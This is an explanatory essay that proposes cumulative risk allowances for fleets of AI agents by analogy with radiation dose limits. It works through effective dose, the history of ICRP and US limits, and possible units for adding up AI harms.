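# Cumulative risk allowances for fleets of AI systems, modelled on radiation dose limits

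## Radiation dose, the rules that limit it, and what a fleet of AI systems is

A cumulative risk allowance is a cap on the total harm, or expected harm, that a group of AI systems may cause in a stated period. The idea is recent for AI and is still mostly a proposal, but radiation protection has used a similar cap for decades. A person who works around X-ray machines, reactors or radioactive materials may receive only a limited amount of radiation in a year, and every exposure on the job counts toward that limit. The comparison is relevant because AI systems now act so often that even a very rare kind of failure can happen many times.

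### What radiation does to the body

Ionising radiation is energy that atoms give off as electromagnetic waves, such as X-rays and gamma rays, or as particles. Everyone receives some. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023), about 80% of the average person's yearly dose comes from natural sources, such as radon gas and cosmic rays, and nearly all the rest comes from medicine.

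In living tissue, the radiation damages cells and their DNA. *About Health Effects of Radiation*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes three possible outcomes for a damaged cell. The cell may repair itself, it may repair itself badly or not at all and survive in an altered form that can eventually lead to cancer, or it may die. The death of a few cells does little harm, since the body recovers and dead cells cannot become cancerous, but widespread cell death can make organs fail.

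Large-scale cell death causes tissue reactions (called "deterministic effects" in older texts), such as reddened skin, burns, hair loss and acute radiation syndrome. These appear only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises. The unit of dose is the sievert (Sv), which weights the amount of radiation by its expected harm. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert, and US law still uses an older unit, the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. WHO puts the threshold for acute radiation syndrome at about 1 Sv. *Rethinking Low-level Radiation Risks*, a University of Cambridge essay by the doctoral researcher Sannah van Balen, gives the natural background dose in the UK as 2 to 8 mSv a year, so even at the top of that range, 1 Sv is more than a century's worth.

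Altered cells that survive cause the stochastic effects, chiefly cancer. "Stochastic" means that who falls ill is a matter of chance. A higher dose makes cancer more likely, perhaps decades later, but no more severe. The current international advice, ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5% per sievert. At that rate, a worker who receives 20 mSv in a year has an extra risk of about one in a thousand, and a second year at the same dose adds the same amount.

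That figure is an average over a population. WHO reports that studies of atomic bomb survivors and radiotherapy patients show a clear rise in cancer above 100 mSv, and that some studies of children who had CT scans suggest a rise between 50 and 100 mSv. At lower doses, the figure depends on the linear no-threshold model, which regulators rely on despite dispute over its assumption that risk stays proportional to dose down to zero.

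Tissue reactions and stochastic effects need different kinds of rule. A dose limit below the threshold prevents a tissue reaction altogether. If the linear model is right, no limit above zero can completely prevent radiation-induced cancer, so a regulator can only hold the probability down to a level it is prepared to accept. Under that model, each millisievert adds the same risk whatever its source, so the quantity to control is a person's total dose. ICRP gives the linear assumption as its basis for adding the doses a person gets from sources outside the body to those from radioactive material inside it.

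### Who makes the rules, and on what principles

ICRP, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, is an independent charity staffed largely by outside experts. By its own account, a congress of radiologists set it up in 1928 in response to the medical community's worries about the effects of radiation. It has no legal power, but bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency incorporate its recommendations into their standards, and national regulators then turn them into binding rules. Many countries review their radiation laws whenever ICRP issues new recommendations, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* (2013).

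The regulator licenses organisations that use radiation, such as power stations, hospitals and universities, and these licensees must comply with its rules. In the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), *Occupational dose limits for adults* makes the licensee, not the worker, responsible for controlling the worker's dose.

ICRP has organised its advice around three principles since 1977. To see how their roles differ, suppose a steel mill wants to install a gauge that uses a radioactive source to measure the thickness of its plate.

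- **Justification.** A decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. The mill has to have a good enough reason to use a radioactive gauge at all.
- **Optimisation.** The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses should all be as low as reasonably achievable, with economic and social factors taken into account. This is the rule that goes by the acronym ALARA, and at the mill it governs how thick the shielding is and how long anyone stands near the gauge.
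- **Limitation.** The total dose to any individual from regulated sources should not exceed a fixed limit. A mill worker's dose from the gauge goes into the same sum as the dose from any other licensed source on the job.

Justification and optimisation concern the gauge, whereas limitation concerns the worker and is the only one of the three principles that requires anyone to keep a total of a particular person's dose. Limitation also applies in the fewest situations. ICRP applies the limits to planned exposure situations, meaning the deliberate operation of a source, but not to emergencies, where a rescuer may have good reason to exceed them.

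### The limits today

The main limits apply to the whole-body dose. *Dose limits*, in ICRP's online reference work ICRPaedia, lists the international figures. The American figure for workers comes from the federal rule, and the figure for the public comes from University of Illinois Chicago's *Dose Limits*, a summary of the Illinois rules.

| Who | ICRP recommendation | US rule in force |
|---|---|---|
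| Adult workers | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with at most 50 mSv in any one year | 50 mSv (5 rem) a year |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv (0.1 rem) a year |

These limits are meant to keep the risk of stochastic effects low. Separate, much higher limits for single parts of the body, such as 500 mSv a year to a worker's skin, are meant to prevent tissue reactions.

The gap between the two columns for workers dates from 1990, when the ICRP recommended cutting the figure from 50 to 20. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept 50 because of its own regulatory experience. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported for the Associated Press that the dose limits are not changing, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said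 the same. The numbers would stay the same, but the proposal would also let a worker exceed certain annual limits if the licensee takes specified steps and the worker's total over several years stays within a cap. It was still a proposal in early December 2026.

The limits do not count natural background radiation or the doses patients receive in medical care. A cap on medical doses could deny someone a scan or a course of radiotherapy that would do them more good than harm. The doses that do count carry over when a worker changes jobs. Under the American rule, a licensee must reduce the dose it allows a worker in the current year by whatever that worker has already received with other employers. A technician who received 30 mSv at one plant in the spring has 20 mSv left for the rest of the year at the next.

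The Illinois rules also show why a limit on the total dose is needed. They set a yearly limit of 100 millirem (1 mSv) for the public and, in areas with unrestricted access, a limit of 2 millirem in any one hour. A person who stayed in such an area at the maximum permitted rate would reach the yearly limit in 50 hours without ever exceeding the hourly one.

### Instances and fleets

Once an AI developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as the available computers allow. An instance is one running copy of a model, or one agent built on it. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and acts through tools, which are software connections that let it send a payment, edit a file or run a program. A deployer is a company that uses a model in its own business, and a fleet is all the instances that one developer or deployer runs. The fleet may be fifty agents that order supplies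 for a retailer, or every copy of a chatbot that answers the public on a given day.

A fleet of AI systems differs from a large staff in how alike its members are and in how much work it handles. A thousand purchasing clerks differ in training, temperament and attention, but a thousand instances of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, so a single event can set many of them wrong at once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 study by Jones, Tong and colleagues led from the AI company Anthropic, states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Many of those are only conversation, but a growing share of the work has direct effects in the world. *The Irreversibility Budget*, a 2026 paper by Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, notes that fleets of agents now move money, deploy code, delete data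 and disclose information. Some of those effects cannot be fully undone.

### Rate times volume

Suppose that a fleet takes a billion actions a day and that one action in a million goes wrong in some way that matters. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the volume:

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day

That comes to 365,000 failures a year from a system that works 99.9999% of the time. If some actions are riskier than others, the expected total is the sum of each action's probability of failure. Whether failures come singly or in bursts doesn't change the average, but it does affect how many happen on the worst day.

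Suppose a regulator permits a failure rate of one in a million. If traffic grows tenfold the next year, to ten billion actions a day, failures rise to 10,000 a day and the fleet still complies. Even if the developer improved the model and halved the rate, the fleet would cause five times as many failures as before. A cap on total failures becomes stricter as the fleet grows. If the fleet may cause 1,000 failures a day, then at ten billion actions a day the tolerable rate falls to one in ten million, and an operator who cannot reach that rate has to run fewer actions or less dangerous ones. In the Illinois example, the hourly limit corresponds to the failure rate, and hours of exposure correspond to traffic.

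Testing before release gives little warning of any of this. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure that occurs once in a million queries. If failures are independent, the fleet in the example has an even chance of producing one within its first minute of operation.

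Jones and colleagues showed a way to narrow the gap. They sampled many answers to each test query, estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful one, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful because a plain pass-or-fail test cannot provide such a forecast at all. But it is a loose basis for an account of risk, since an error of a factor of ten either way turns 1,000 expected failures into anything from 100 to 10,000.

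Existing safety rules for AI mostly apply to a model or to an action. Tests before release assess the model and inform the decision to put it into service. Controls during operation apply to the action. One delays a payment until it is safe to settle, another checks that the agent has the authority for its next action, and a third inspects the contents of a message. Mohammadi, who surveys these controls, finds none that keeps a running balance across agents, and in the paper's simulations the overshoot that results from this gap grows with the size of the fleet. The closest existing controls are quotas and rate limits, which count one known unit such as calls to a service, and trading firms' pre-trade checks, which add up only financial exposure.

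The sum above leaves out most of what makes it hard for a regulator or an operator to limit a fleet's cumulative harm the way the law limits a worker's radiation dose. It counts every failure as one unit, though a misdirected payment and a leaked medical record have no obvious common measure. Its figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. It also applies the cap to the machines that cause the harm, while a dose limit applies to the person who receives the dose.

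## What is counted: the sievert and candidate units of AI harm

A worker's radiation exposures can be very different, so adding them up requires a common unit. Gamma rays from a source across the room pass through the whole body, while inhaled radioactive dust may irradiate little except the lungs. Until 1977, radiation protection mostly handled these two kinds of exposure separately, with limits on external exposure and maximum intake levels for each radioactive substance, as the NRC recounts in its July 2026 proposal. That year ICRP recommended a single quantity that covers both. It is now called effective dose, and the whole-body limits apply to it.

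### From energy to effective dose

The calculation starts with the absorbed dose, D, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram. An assessor averages the dose over a whole organ, then applies two sets of weights because equal absorbed doses do not do equal harm. The current weights come from ICRP's 2007 recommendations.

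The radiation weighting factor, w_R, accounts for the type of radiation. It is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons, and 20 for alpha particles, the heavy particles that plutonium, radon and similar substances give off. For neutrons it varies with their energy and peaks at about 20. Absorbed dose multiplied by w_R gives the equivalent dose to an organ, in sieverts.

The tissue weighting factor, w_T, is the organ's share of the total harm when the whole body receives a uniform dose. The lungs, stomach, colon, breast and red bone marrow each have a weight of 0.12, and the gonads have 0.08. The liver, thyroid, bladder and oesophagus have 0.04 each, and the skin, brain, salivary glands and bone surface have 0.01 each. A group of remaining tissues shares another 0.12. The weights add up to 1, so a person who receives 10 mSv in every organ has an effective dose of 10 mSv. In full,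 the effective dose E is:

E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

Here D_T,R is the absorbed dose in tissue T from radiation R. The inner sum runs over the types of radiation and the outer one over the tissues.

Suppose that gamma rays and inhaled alpha-emitting dust irradiate a worker's lungs and liver, and that the dose to every other organ is negligible.

| Organ | Gamma (w_R = 1) | Alpha (w_R = 20) | Equivalent dose | w_T | Contribution to E |
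|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 2 mGy | 0.5 mGy | 2 + 10 = 12 mSv | 0.12 | 1.44 mSv |
| Liver | 3 mGy | 0.1 mGy | 3 + 2 = 5 mSv | 0.04 | 0.20 mSv |

The effective dose is 1.64 mSv. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the half a milligray of alpha radiation in the lungs, and only about an eighth comes from the liver, although the liver absorbed more energy per kilogram than the lungs did.

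Radioactive dust that stays in the body keeps irradiating it for years. For a worker, ICRP adds up the dose it will deliver over the next 50 years and assigns the total to the year of intake.

### Why the sievert is a unit of risk

*Low doses of ionising radiation* (Harrison, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes dose as a surrogate for risk. ICRP's coefficient converts dose to risk at about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer, or 5 in 10,000 per rem. The worker in the example received 0.00164 Sv, which gives a fatal cancer risk of 0.00164 × 0.05 = 0.000082, or about one in 12,000.

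The 5% is rounded. ICRP's detailed estimates are 5.7% per sievert for the whole population and 4.2% for adults of working age. They include cancers that patients survive, and weight each kind of cancer by how often it is fatal, how many years of life are lost and how much it reduces quality of life. The coefficient therefore already combines unlike harms, and someone had to decide how much a curable cancer counts relative to a fatal one.

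Individual risks also differ from the population average. Harrison and colleagues report that the lifetime risk from a given dose is about 40–60% higher for women than for men, and up to two or three times higher for people exposed young. ICRP therefore advises against using effective dose to estimate a particular person's risk. The coefficient also leaves out diseases of the heart and circulation. Harrison and colleagues note that if the risk of these diseases were also proportional to dose, the total risk at low doses might roughly double.

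### The weights are judgements, and they change

ICRP describes its radiation weights as "selected by judgement" from a broad range of experiments. For alpha particles, the limited human evidence suggests a factor of 10 to 20 for lung and liver cancer and a lower factor for bone cancer and leukaemia, but ICRP uses 20 for all of them. It treats each chosen value as a convention with no margin of error, because deciding whether a worker is over the limit requires a single number.

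ICRP has issued three sets of tissue weights, in 1977, 1990 and 2007. In 2007 it cut the weight for the gonads from 0.20 to 0.08, because the estimated risk of heritable disease had fallen sharply, and raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12. A dose of 10 mSv to the breast alone, which counted as 0.5 mSv under the 1990 weights, now counts as 1.2 mSv. ICRP's estimate of the average risk of death per sievert has changed even more, from 1% after the 1977 recommendations to five times that in 1990.

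Even so, ICRP regards earlier dose assessments as adequate and does not generally recommend recalculating them. The total for a long career can therefore combine doses calculated with different sets of weights. The American rules are still based largely on the 1977 system. The NRC's proposal would let licensees use newer methods, so two plants could record different doses for the same exposure. The system allows this because controlling exposure requires a consistent rule more than an exact estimate of anyone's risk.

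A rule under which doses do not add up does more damage than a change of weights, and ICRP's early versions had such a rule. In 1977 ICRP gave the organs without their own weight a combined weight of 0.30, split equally among the five that had received the highest doses. Suppose that one exposure gives 10 mSv to each of five such organs, and a later one gives 10 mSv to each of five others. An assessor who treats the exposures separately gets 3 mSv for each, or 6 mSv in total, but one who treats them as a single exposure gets only 3 mSv, because only five of the ten organs count. The 2007 version avoids this by averaging over a fixed list of tissues. An AI severity scale that recorded only the worst type of harm in each incident would have the same flaw as the 1977 rule.

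### Counting AI incidents

AI has no counterpart to the sievert. The simplest substitute is a count of incidents. A radiation dose is recorded at the time of exposure, often decades before any cancer appears, and nobody has to find out who fell ill. An incident is recorded only after something has gone wrong, so a cap on incidents stops a fleet only after the harm, unless the operator can estimate each action's expected harm and deduct it from the allowance in advance.

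A count needs an agreed definition. The EU's AI Act, which *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
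- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead proposes ranking events by severity. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and has further categories for hazards that have not yet caused harm.

Someone also has to report incidents before they can be counted, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that AI incident reporting does not yet exist on a wide scale. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* draws on only 1,600 reported incidents from the public AI Incident Database. At 1,000 failures a day, the hypothetical fleet in the previous section would pass that number within two days. Most of its failures would never appear in a news report, so an allowance would have to rely on the operator's own logs.

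The operator would also have some control over the number. If a faulty update makes a thousand agents overpay the same supplier, that could be counted as one incident or a thousand. ICRP faces a similar difficulty with sources of radiation, and warns against artificially dividing a source to avoid having to take protective action. A regulator would need a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins.

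A count can include breaches of privacy, damage to reputation and political harm if the definition is broad enough. It does not measure the size of each harm, so one leaked address counts as much as a leak of a million medical records.

### Weighting incidents by severity

Severity weights are the obvious remedy, and several scales exist. An older one in the AI Incident Database, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives each incident a single overall level. "Severe" covers the death or grave injury of a small number of people, as well as significant disruption of civil liberties or political interests across a region or a country. Near misses count as well. The scale gives no reason for rating a few deaths and a regional disruption of civil liberties as equally severe.

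Newer scales avoid that comparison. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) rates each incident separately in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms, and does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used the same ten categories in a survey of experts and defined each level. The current version of the scale, in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, making thirteen categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

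These levels are ranks, so adding them up makes no sense until someone assigns each a number, and the choice of numbers can change which fleet scores higher. Suppose that in a year one fleet causes 100 incidents at level 2 and another causes a single incident at level 5. If an incident's score equals its level, the first fleet scores 200 and the second scores 5. If an incident scores 1 at level 1 and ten times more at each level above that, the first fleet scores 1,000 and the second scores 10,000.

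Mylius used a language model to rate the incidents, and spot checks suggested that for about a fifth of them its rating differed from a human's by one or two points. Each point on the scale is a tenfold step, so that is an error by a factor of ten or a hundred. Disagreements were more common in the qualitative categories, where the rating depends on how the reports describe what happened.

ICRP's tissue weights are all estimates of the same quantity, an organ's share of the harm from cancer and heritable disease, so new evidence can show that a weight is wrong. No comparable evidence could show how many leaked medical records equal a broken arm. A committee could still choose a figure, as governments often have to, but it would have to defend that figure as a policy.

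The scales also miss the harms for which a cumulative allowance should be most useful. MIT notes that its scale rates individual incidents, so it does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. The total harm from a million slightly misleading answers may be large even if each answer is rated negligible.

### Money lost after recovery

Money is much easier to add. Suppose that a fleet pays suppliers $5,000 at a time, that one payment in a thousand goes to the wrong account, and that the bank recovers 80% of misdirected money. The expected loss per payment is:

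0.001 × $5,000 × 0.20 = $1

The operator can deduct $1 from the allowance before each payment goes out, so 10,000 payments use up $10,000. Mohammadi's irreversibility budget, the 2026 design for fleets of agents, also measures each action by the harm that remains after recovery.

This requires an error rate and a recovery rate for each kind of action, both of which an operator with good payment records could estimate. The method also works reasonably well for damaged goods and interrupted services. It fails when recovery is impossible and the loss has no market price, as when a hospital reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. Courts and statutes set compensation and fines for such losses, but the amounts may be far from what the patient lost. A dollar total also counts a $1,000 loss as the same harm whether it falls on a pensioner or a bank.

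A total in dollars would be biased towards harm that is easy to see. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguishes tangible harm from intangible harm, which is not directly observable or has no physical effect, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. An operator under a dollar cap would have a strong reason to cut payment errors and much less reason to protect privacy.

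### Expected deaths and injuries

Expected deaths or injuries would be the closest match to the sievert, and the unit fits existing practice in product safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that an international guide for safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Some proposals for AI risk thresholds also use expected deaths.

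If a fleet gave two million answers a month about doses of medicine, and one answer in a million led to a serious injury, the operator would deduct two expected injuries a month from its allowance. That injury rate would be hard to estimate. ICRP's coefficient relies heavily on studies that followed survivors of the atomic bombs for more than 40 years, and the human body did not change over that period. But a developer may replace a model several times a year, and each replacement could have a different rate. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on advanced AI to this kind of rapid change.

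Estimating the expected number of injuries may be worth the effort for fleets that drive vehicles or advise patients, because injury is the main risk. For a fleet that sends emails and orders supplies, that number would be close to zero even if the fleet harmed people's privacy, their reputations or an election.

### One total or several accounts

A regulator can avoid comparing these harms by keeping a separate account for each. A fleet might have one yearly allowance in dollars, another in expected injuries and a third in people whose private records it exposes. An action may go ahead only if every account it draws on has enough left. If an agent emails 200 patients' records to the wrong clinic and the hospital spends $3,000 correcting the mistake, the privacy account falls by 200 people and the money account by $3,000.

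Separate accounts also suit the available data. MIT warns that one incident can cause several types of harm, so its counts overlap across categories. Adding the categories together would count some incidents more than once, but the same incident can correctly be recorded in two separate accounts.

Radiation protection still tracks some doses separately, even though the sievert gives them a common unit. The skin has a weight of only 0.01, so a dose of 2,000 mSv to the skin alone would add 20 mSv to a worker's effective dose. That is within ICRP's limit for a single year, but it is four times the separate limit for skin, which exists to prevent burns. ICRP also advises regulators not to add together the doses a person receives as a worker, as a patient and as a member of the public.

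Keeping several accounts has its own problems. A fleet can come close to every limit at once and still comply, just as a worker before 1977 could in principle reach the limits for external and internal exposure in the same year. An operator that has nearly used up its privacy allowance may be tempted to record a leak as a financial loss. The regulator also has to choose the accounts, and existing lists of harms differ. The OECD's seven types include reputational harm but have no separate category for privacy, while MIT's list has a category for privacy but none for reputational harm. The OECD also leaves the question of how to judge an incident's seriousness for further discussion. Political harm would still lack a usable unit even if it had its own account.

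A single total is reasonable for a fleet with a narrow job, such as making payments, since nearly all its failures are losses of the same kind. For a general-purpose fleet, a separate total for each kind of harm is better on present evidence. ICRP could combine external and internal exposure because both cause cancer and it had an estimate of the risk from each, but nobody has a comparable estimate that covers a lost payment, an injury and a leaked medical record.

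## How the numerical limits were set

The dose limit for radiation workers has fallen by a factor of more than 30 since the 1920s. The first limits were set at a dose that seemed to cause no injury, whereas the current international limit is based on the highest risk of death that ICRP thought a worker could reasonably tolerate.

| Year | Limit for workers | Approximate yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
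| 1925 | One-hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month | 700 mSv |
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day (ICRP) | 600 mSv |
| 1934 or 1936 | 0.1 roentgen a day (US) | 300 mSv |
| 1949 | 0.3 rem a week to the bone marrow | 150 mSv |
| 1957 | 5 rem a year | 50 mSv |
| 1990 | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 mSv in any one | 20 mSv on average |

### Doses that caused no visible injury

The first doctors to use X-rays had no instruments to measure them, so they judged a beam by how much it reddened the skin of a hand. That took roughly 600 rem. In 1924 Arthur Mutscheller used the skin-reddening dose as a yardstick for a safe level of exposure. He studied physicians and technicians who worked in shielded rooms and estimated that they received about a tenth of a skin-reddening dose each month. None of them showed any sign of injury. Mutscheller divided the figure by ten for safety, and in a paper published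 in 1925 he recommended a limit of one-hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month:

600 rem × 0.01 × 12 = 72 rem a year, or about 700 mSv

He called this a "tolerance dose", meaning a dose the body could receive indefinitely without harm. ICRP adopted a tolerance dose of 0.2 roentgen a day in 1934. The roentgen measures the electric charge that X-rays produce in air, and one roentgen of X-rays is about equal to one rem. The American advisory committee chose half of ICRP's figure, and the wartime atomic bomb project used the same limit. Sources disagree on when the committee chose it. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, an appendix to a US National Academies volume, gives 1936. Other histories give 1934, and *The controversy over radiation safety*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, dates the first recommended tolerance doses to that year. The committee may have agreed on the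 figure in one year and published it in the other.

The first limit for radium inside the body, set in 1941, followed the same reasoning. Doctors had observed 27 people with radium in their bodies, and harm seemed to occur only at one microgram or more. The committee set the limit at a tenth of that amount, and its members agreed that they would be comfortable if their own children carried that much.

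This method can detect only injuries that appear during the observation period. Leukaemia can take up to 25 years to appear after exposure, and solid tumours usually take 25 to 40, so Mutscheller could not know whether his healthy technicians would later develop cancer.

### From a tolerance dose to a permissible one

In 1954 the American committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". According to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, it also accepted the linear no-threshold model as its guide. Under that model no dose is harmless, so the old term, which suggested a safe dose, no longer fit.

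ICRP recommended a limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year in 1957, when the main worry was inherited damage. An early study of children born to atomic bomb survivors had suggested a change in the ratio of boys to girls, and experiments on fruit flies and mammals had shown that high doses cause mutations. Later analysis showed that the study of survivors' children was wrong, but by then leukaemia was becoming more common among the survivors, and solid tumours followed. ICRP kept the limit at 50 mSv but had to justify it on different grounds.

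It gave one in 1977, when it published its first numerical estimates of cancer risk. Roger Clarke, a former ICRP chairman, describes the reasoning in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). ICRP compared radiation work with industries known for high safety standards, in which accidents killed no more than one worker in 10,000 each year. Where the 50 mSv limit was in force, workers received about 5 mSv a year on average. ICRP's estimate of the fatal cancer risk was then 1% per sievert, so the average worker's risk from a year's work was:

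0.005 Sv × 0.01 per Sv = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

That was well within the range for safe industries. But a worker who received the full 50 mSv had a risk of one in 2,000, five times the benchmark. Clarke points out that ICRP compared averages with averages and left out the most exposed workers. He also finds little discussion in the 1977 advice of why the limit should be 50 mSv. ICRP used the comparison to defend an existing limit, and could have used it to defend several others equally well, provided average doses stayed low.

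### The line at one in a thousand

In the 1980s, researchers revised their estimates of the bomb survivors' radiation doses. The survivors were also developing more solid tumours than expected. In earlier forecasts, researchers had assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to those that occur naturally. The new data fitted a model in which radiation raises the natural cancer rate by a percentage, which predicts many more cancers in old age, when the natural rate is high. ICRP's estimate of the fatal cancer risk to workers rose from 1% to 4% per sievert.

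ICRP at first resisted a lower limit. In 1987 it acknowledged that the risk might have doubled, but argued that the duty to optimise kept doses far below the limit anyway. By 1990 it accepted that it needed a new limit, and this time it started from the level of risk. It called a risk "unacceptable" if no reasonable person would choose to run it in normal work, "tolerable" if it was unwelcome but bearable, and "acceptable" if it needed no further reduction. It would set the dose limit at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable.

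To set that boundary, ICRP considered a worker's yearly probability of death. One in 100 was clearly too high, since such a job would probably kill anyone who stayed in it for a whole career. Clarke wrote for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that a risk of one in 1,000 "can hardly be called totally unacceptable" if the worker knows about it and gets a benefit in return, and the employer has done everything reasonable to reduce it. ICRP adopted one in 1,000 as the boundary.

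Converting this line into a dose took another judgement, because the risk from radiation is not spread evenly over a lifetime. ICRP calculated the yearly risk of death for people who received 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv in every year from age 18 to 65. At 50 mSv, the risk passes one in 1,000 in the worker's mid-fifties. At 20 mSv it does so in the early sixties, and it peaks in the late seventies. A strict reading of the line would therefore have ruled out 20 mSv as well. ICRP decided to give weight to the lifetime total and the yearly average too, partly because a risk late in life may matter less than the same risk at 40. The lifetime sum for 20 mSv a year is:

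20 mSv × 47 years = 940 mSv, or about 1 Sv

0.94 Sv × 4% per Sv = 3.8%

The total risk comes to about 5%, including allowances for cancers that patients survive and for inherited disease. This is close to the 4.7% that results from a risk of one in 1,000 per year over 47 years. For comparison, nearly a quarter of people die of cancer anyway.

ICRP's drafting group proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv a year, but the twelve members of the main commission split six to six, in the only vote that Clarke knows of. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the flat limit but refused to use a casting vote. The compromise was to average the limit over five years, which kept 50 mSv permissible in a single year.

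The US kept the older limit of 50 mSv a year. In May 1991, after ICRP had already recommended 20 mSv, the NRC issued rules that largely followed the 1977 advice. It justified its limit as ICRP had in 1977, on the grounds that the risk roughly matched death rates in other industries. According to the foreword to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency history, the US kept the older limit because it had just finished a long revision of its rules and did not want to start again. At the 1990 estimate of 4% per sievert, a worker who receives 50 mSv in a year takes on a one in 500 risk of fatal cancer, twice the yearly risk ICRP used as its cutoff.

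### Why the public gets less

ICRP found it harder to draw a line for the public. People generally seemed to regard a yearly risk of one in a million as trivial, but objected to imposed risks as they approached one in 10,000. ICRP also looked at how much natural background radiation varies from place to place, leaving out radon. It settled on 1 mSv a year. Over a lifetime of 70 years, at the whole-population risk of 5% per sievert, that gives:

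1 mSv × 70 years = 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv

0.07 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.35%

ICRP's own estimate is 0.4%.

The dose limit for workers is 20 times the limit for the public. Differences in exposure time and sensitivity explain only a small part of this gap. Members of the public may be exposed from birth to death rather than for a working life, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 (70 years against 47). The public also includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, and the higher average sensitivity accounts for another factor of 1.25 (5% against 4%). Together, the two differences account for a factor of less than two.

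Most of the remainder comes from the conditions that ICRP attached to the one-in-1,000 line. A radiographer knows about the risk, is paid to do the job and can leave it. The employer can measure the radiographer's dose and move them to other work as it accumulates. Someone who lives beside a nuclear plant may not have agreed to the risk and gains little from the exposure. They also wear no dosemeter, so a lower limit leaves room for doses that nobody has measured.

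People harmed by a fleet of AI agents are usually in the same position as the neighbour. A supplier whose payment goes to the wrong account, or a patient whose records leak, may not know that the fleet exists. By ICRP's reasoning, the tolerable risk for them is much lower than for a worker who has accepted the job.

### Whether a limit is a licence to harm

A legal dose limit of 20 mSv a year can seem to permit an employer to give every worker a 4% chance of a fatal cancer.

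Radiation authorities have long insisted that the limit is not an entitlement. Around 1960 the Federal Radiation Council, a body of US cabinet secretaries and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, stopped using the phrase "maximum permissible dose". It issued "radiation protection guides" instead, and said that nobody should exceed one without carefully considering the reasons. According to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, it also wanted doses kept "as far below this guide as practicable". ICRP's three categories have the same purpose. A dose just under the limit falls outside the "unacceptable" category, but it becomes acceptable only once the employer has done what is reasonable to reduce it.

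This answer is sound as long as something other than the limit keeps doses low. The 1977 comparison depended on an average dose of a tenth of the limit, which the limit did not guarantee. If every worker had received the full 50 mSv, the average risk would have been ten times higher without any breach of the limit. The NRC's 2026 proposal to drop ALARA from its rules therefore makes the objection more serious for the US, although the proposal would replace ALARA with other controls on doses below the limits.

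The objection also has more force for AI. It takes effort to give a whole workforce exactly the maximum dose, and no employer gains from the radiation itself. An operator that tracks its fleet's losses automatically could reach the cap on the last day of the year, and would have a reason to, because each extra action earns money. A regulator should therefore choose a total it would be willing to see used in full, or impose a separate duty to stay below it. It should also make clear that the allowance does not excuse the operator from compensating anyone. If the fleet misdirects a $5,000 payment, the operator still owes the supplier that money, even if plenty of the allowance is left.

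### Attempts to set numbers for AI

Other industries already express tolerable risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, which leaves a middle band much like ICRP's.

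Both of these are rates, but a fleet allowance needs a total. To calculate a total from either rate, someone must first set the number of flight-hours or plants.

AI companies have mostly set a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability as a proxy for risk that often leaves out the circumstances that turn an ability into harm. Koessler and colleagues had recommended expected harm as the measure for misuse. In their scheme, companies use estimates of harm to help set capability thresholds, but those estimates alone do not determine whether a company may release a model.

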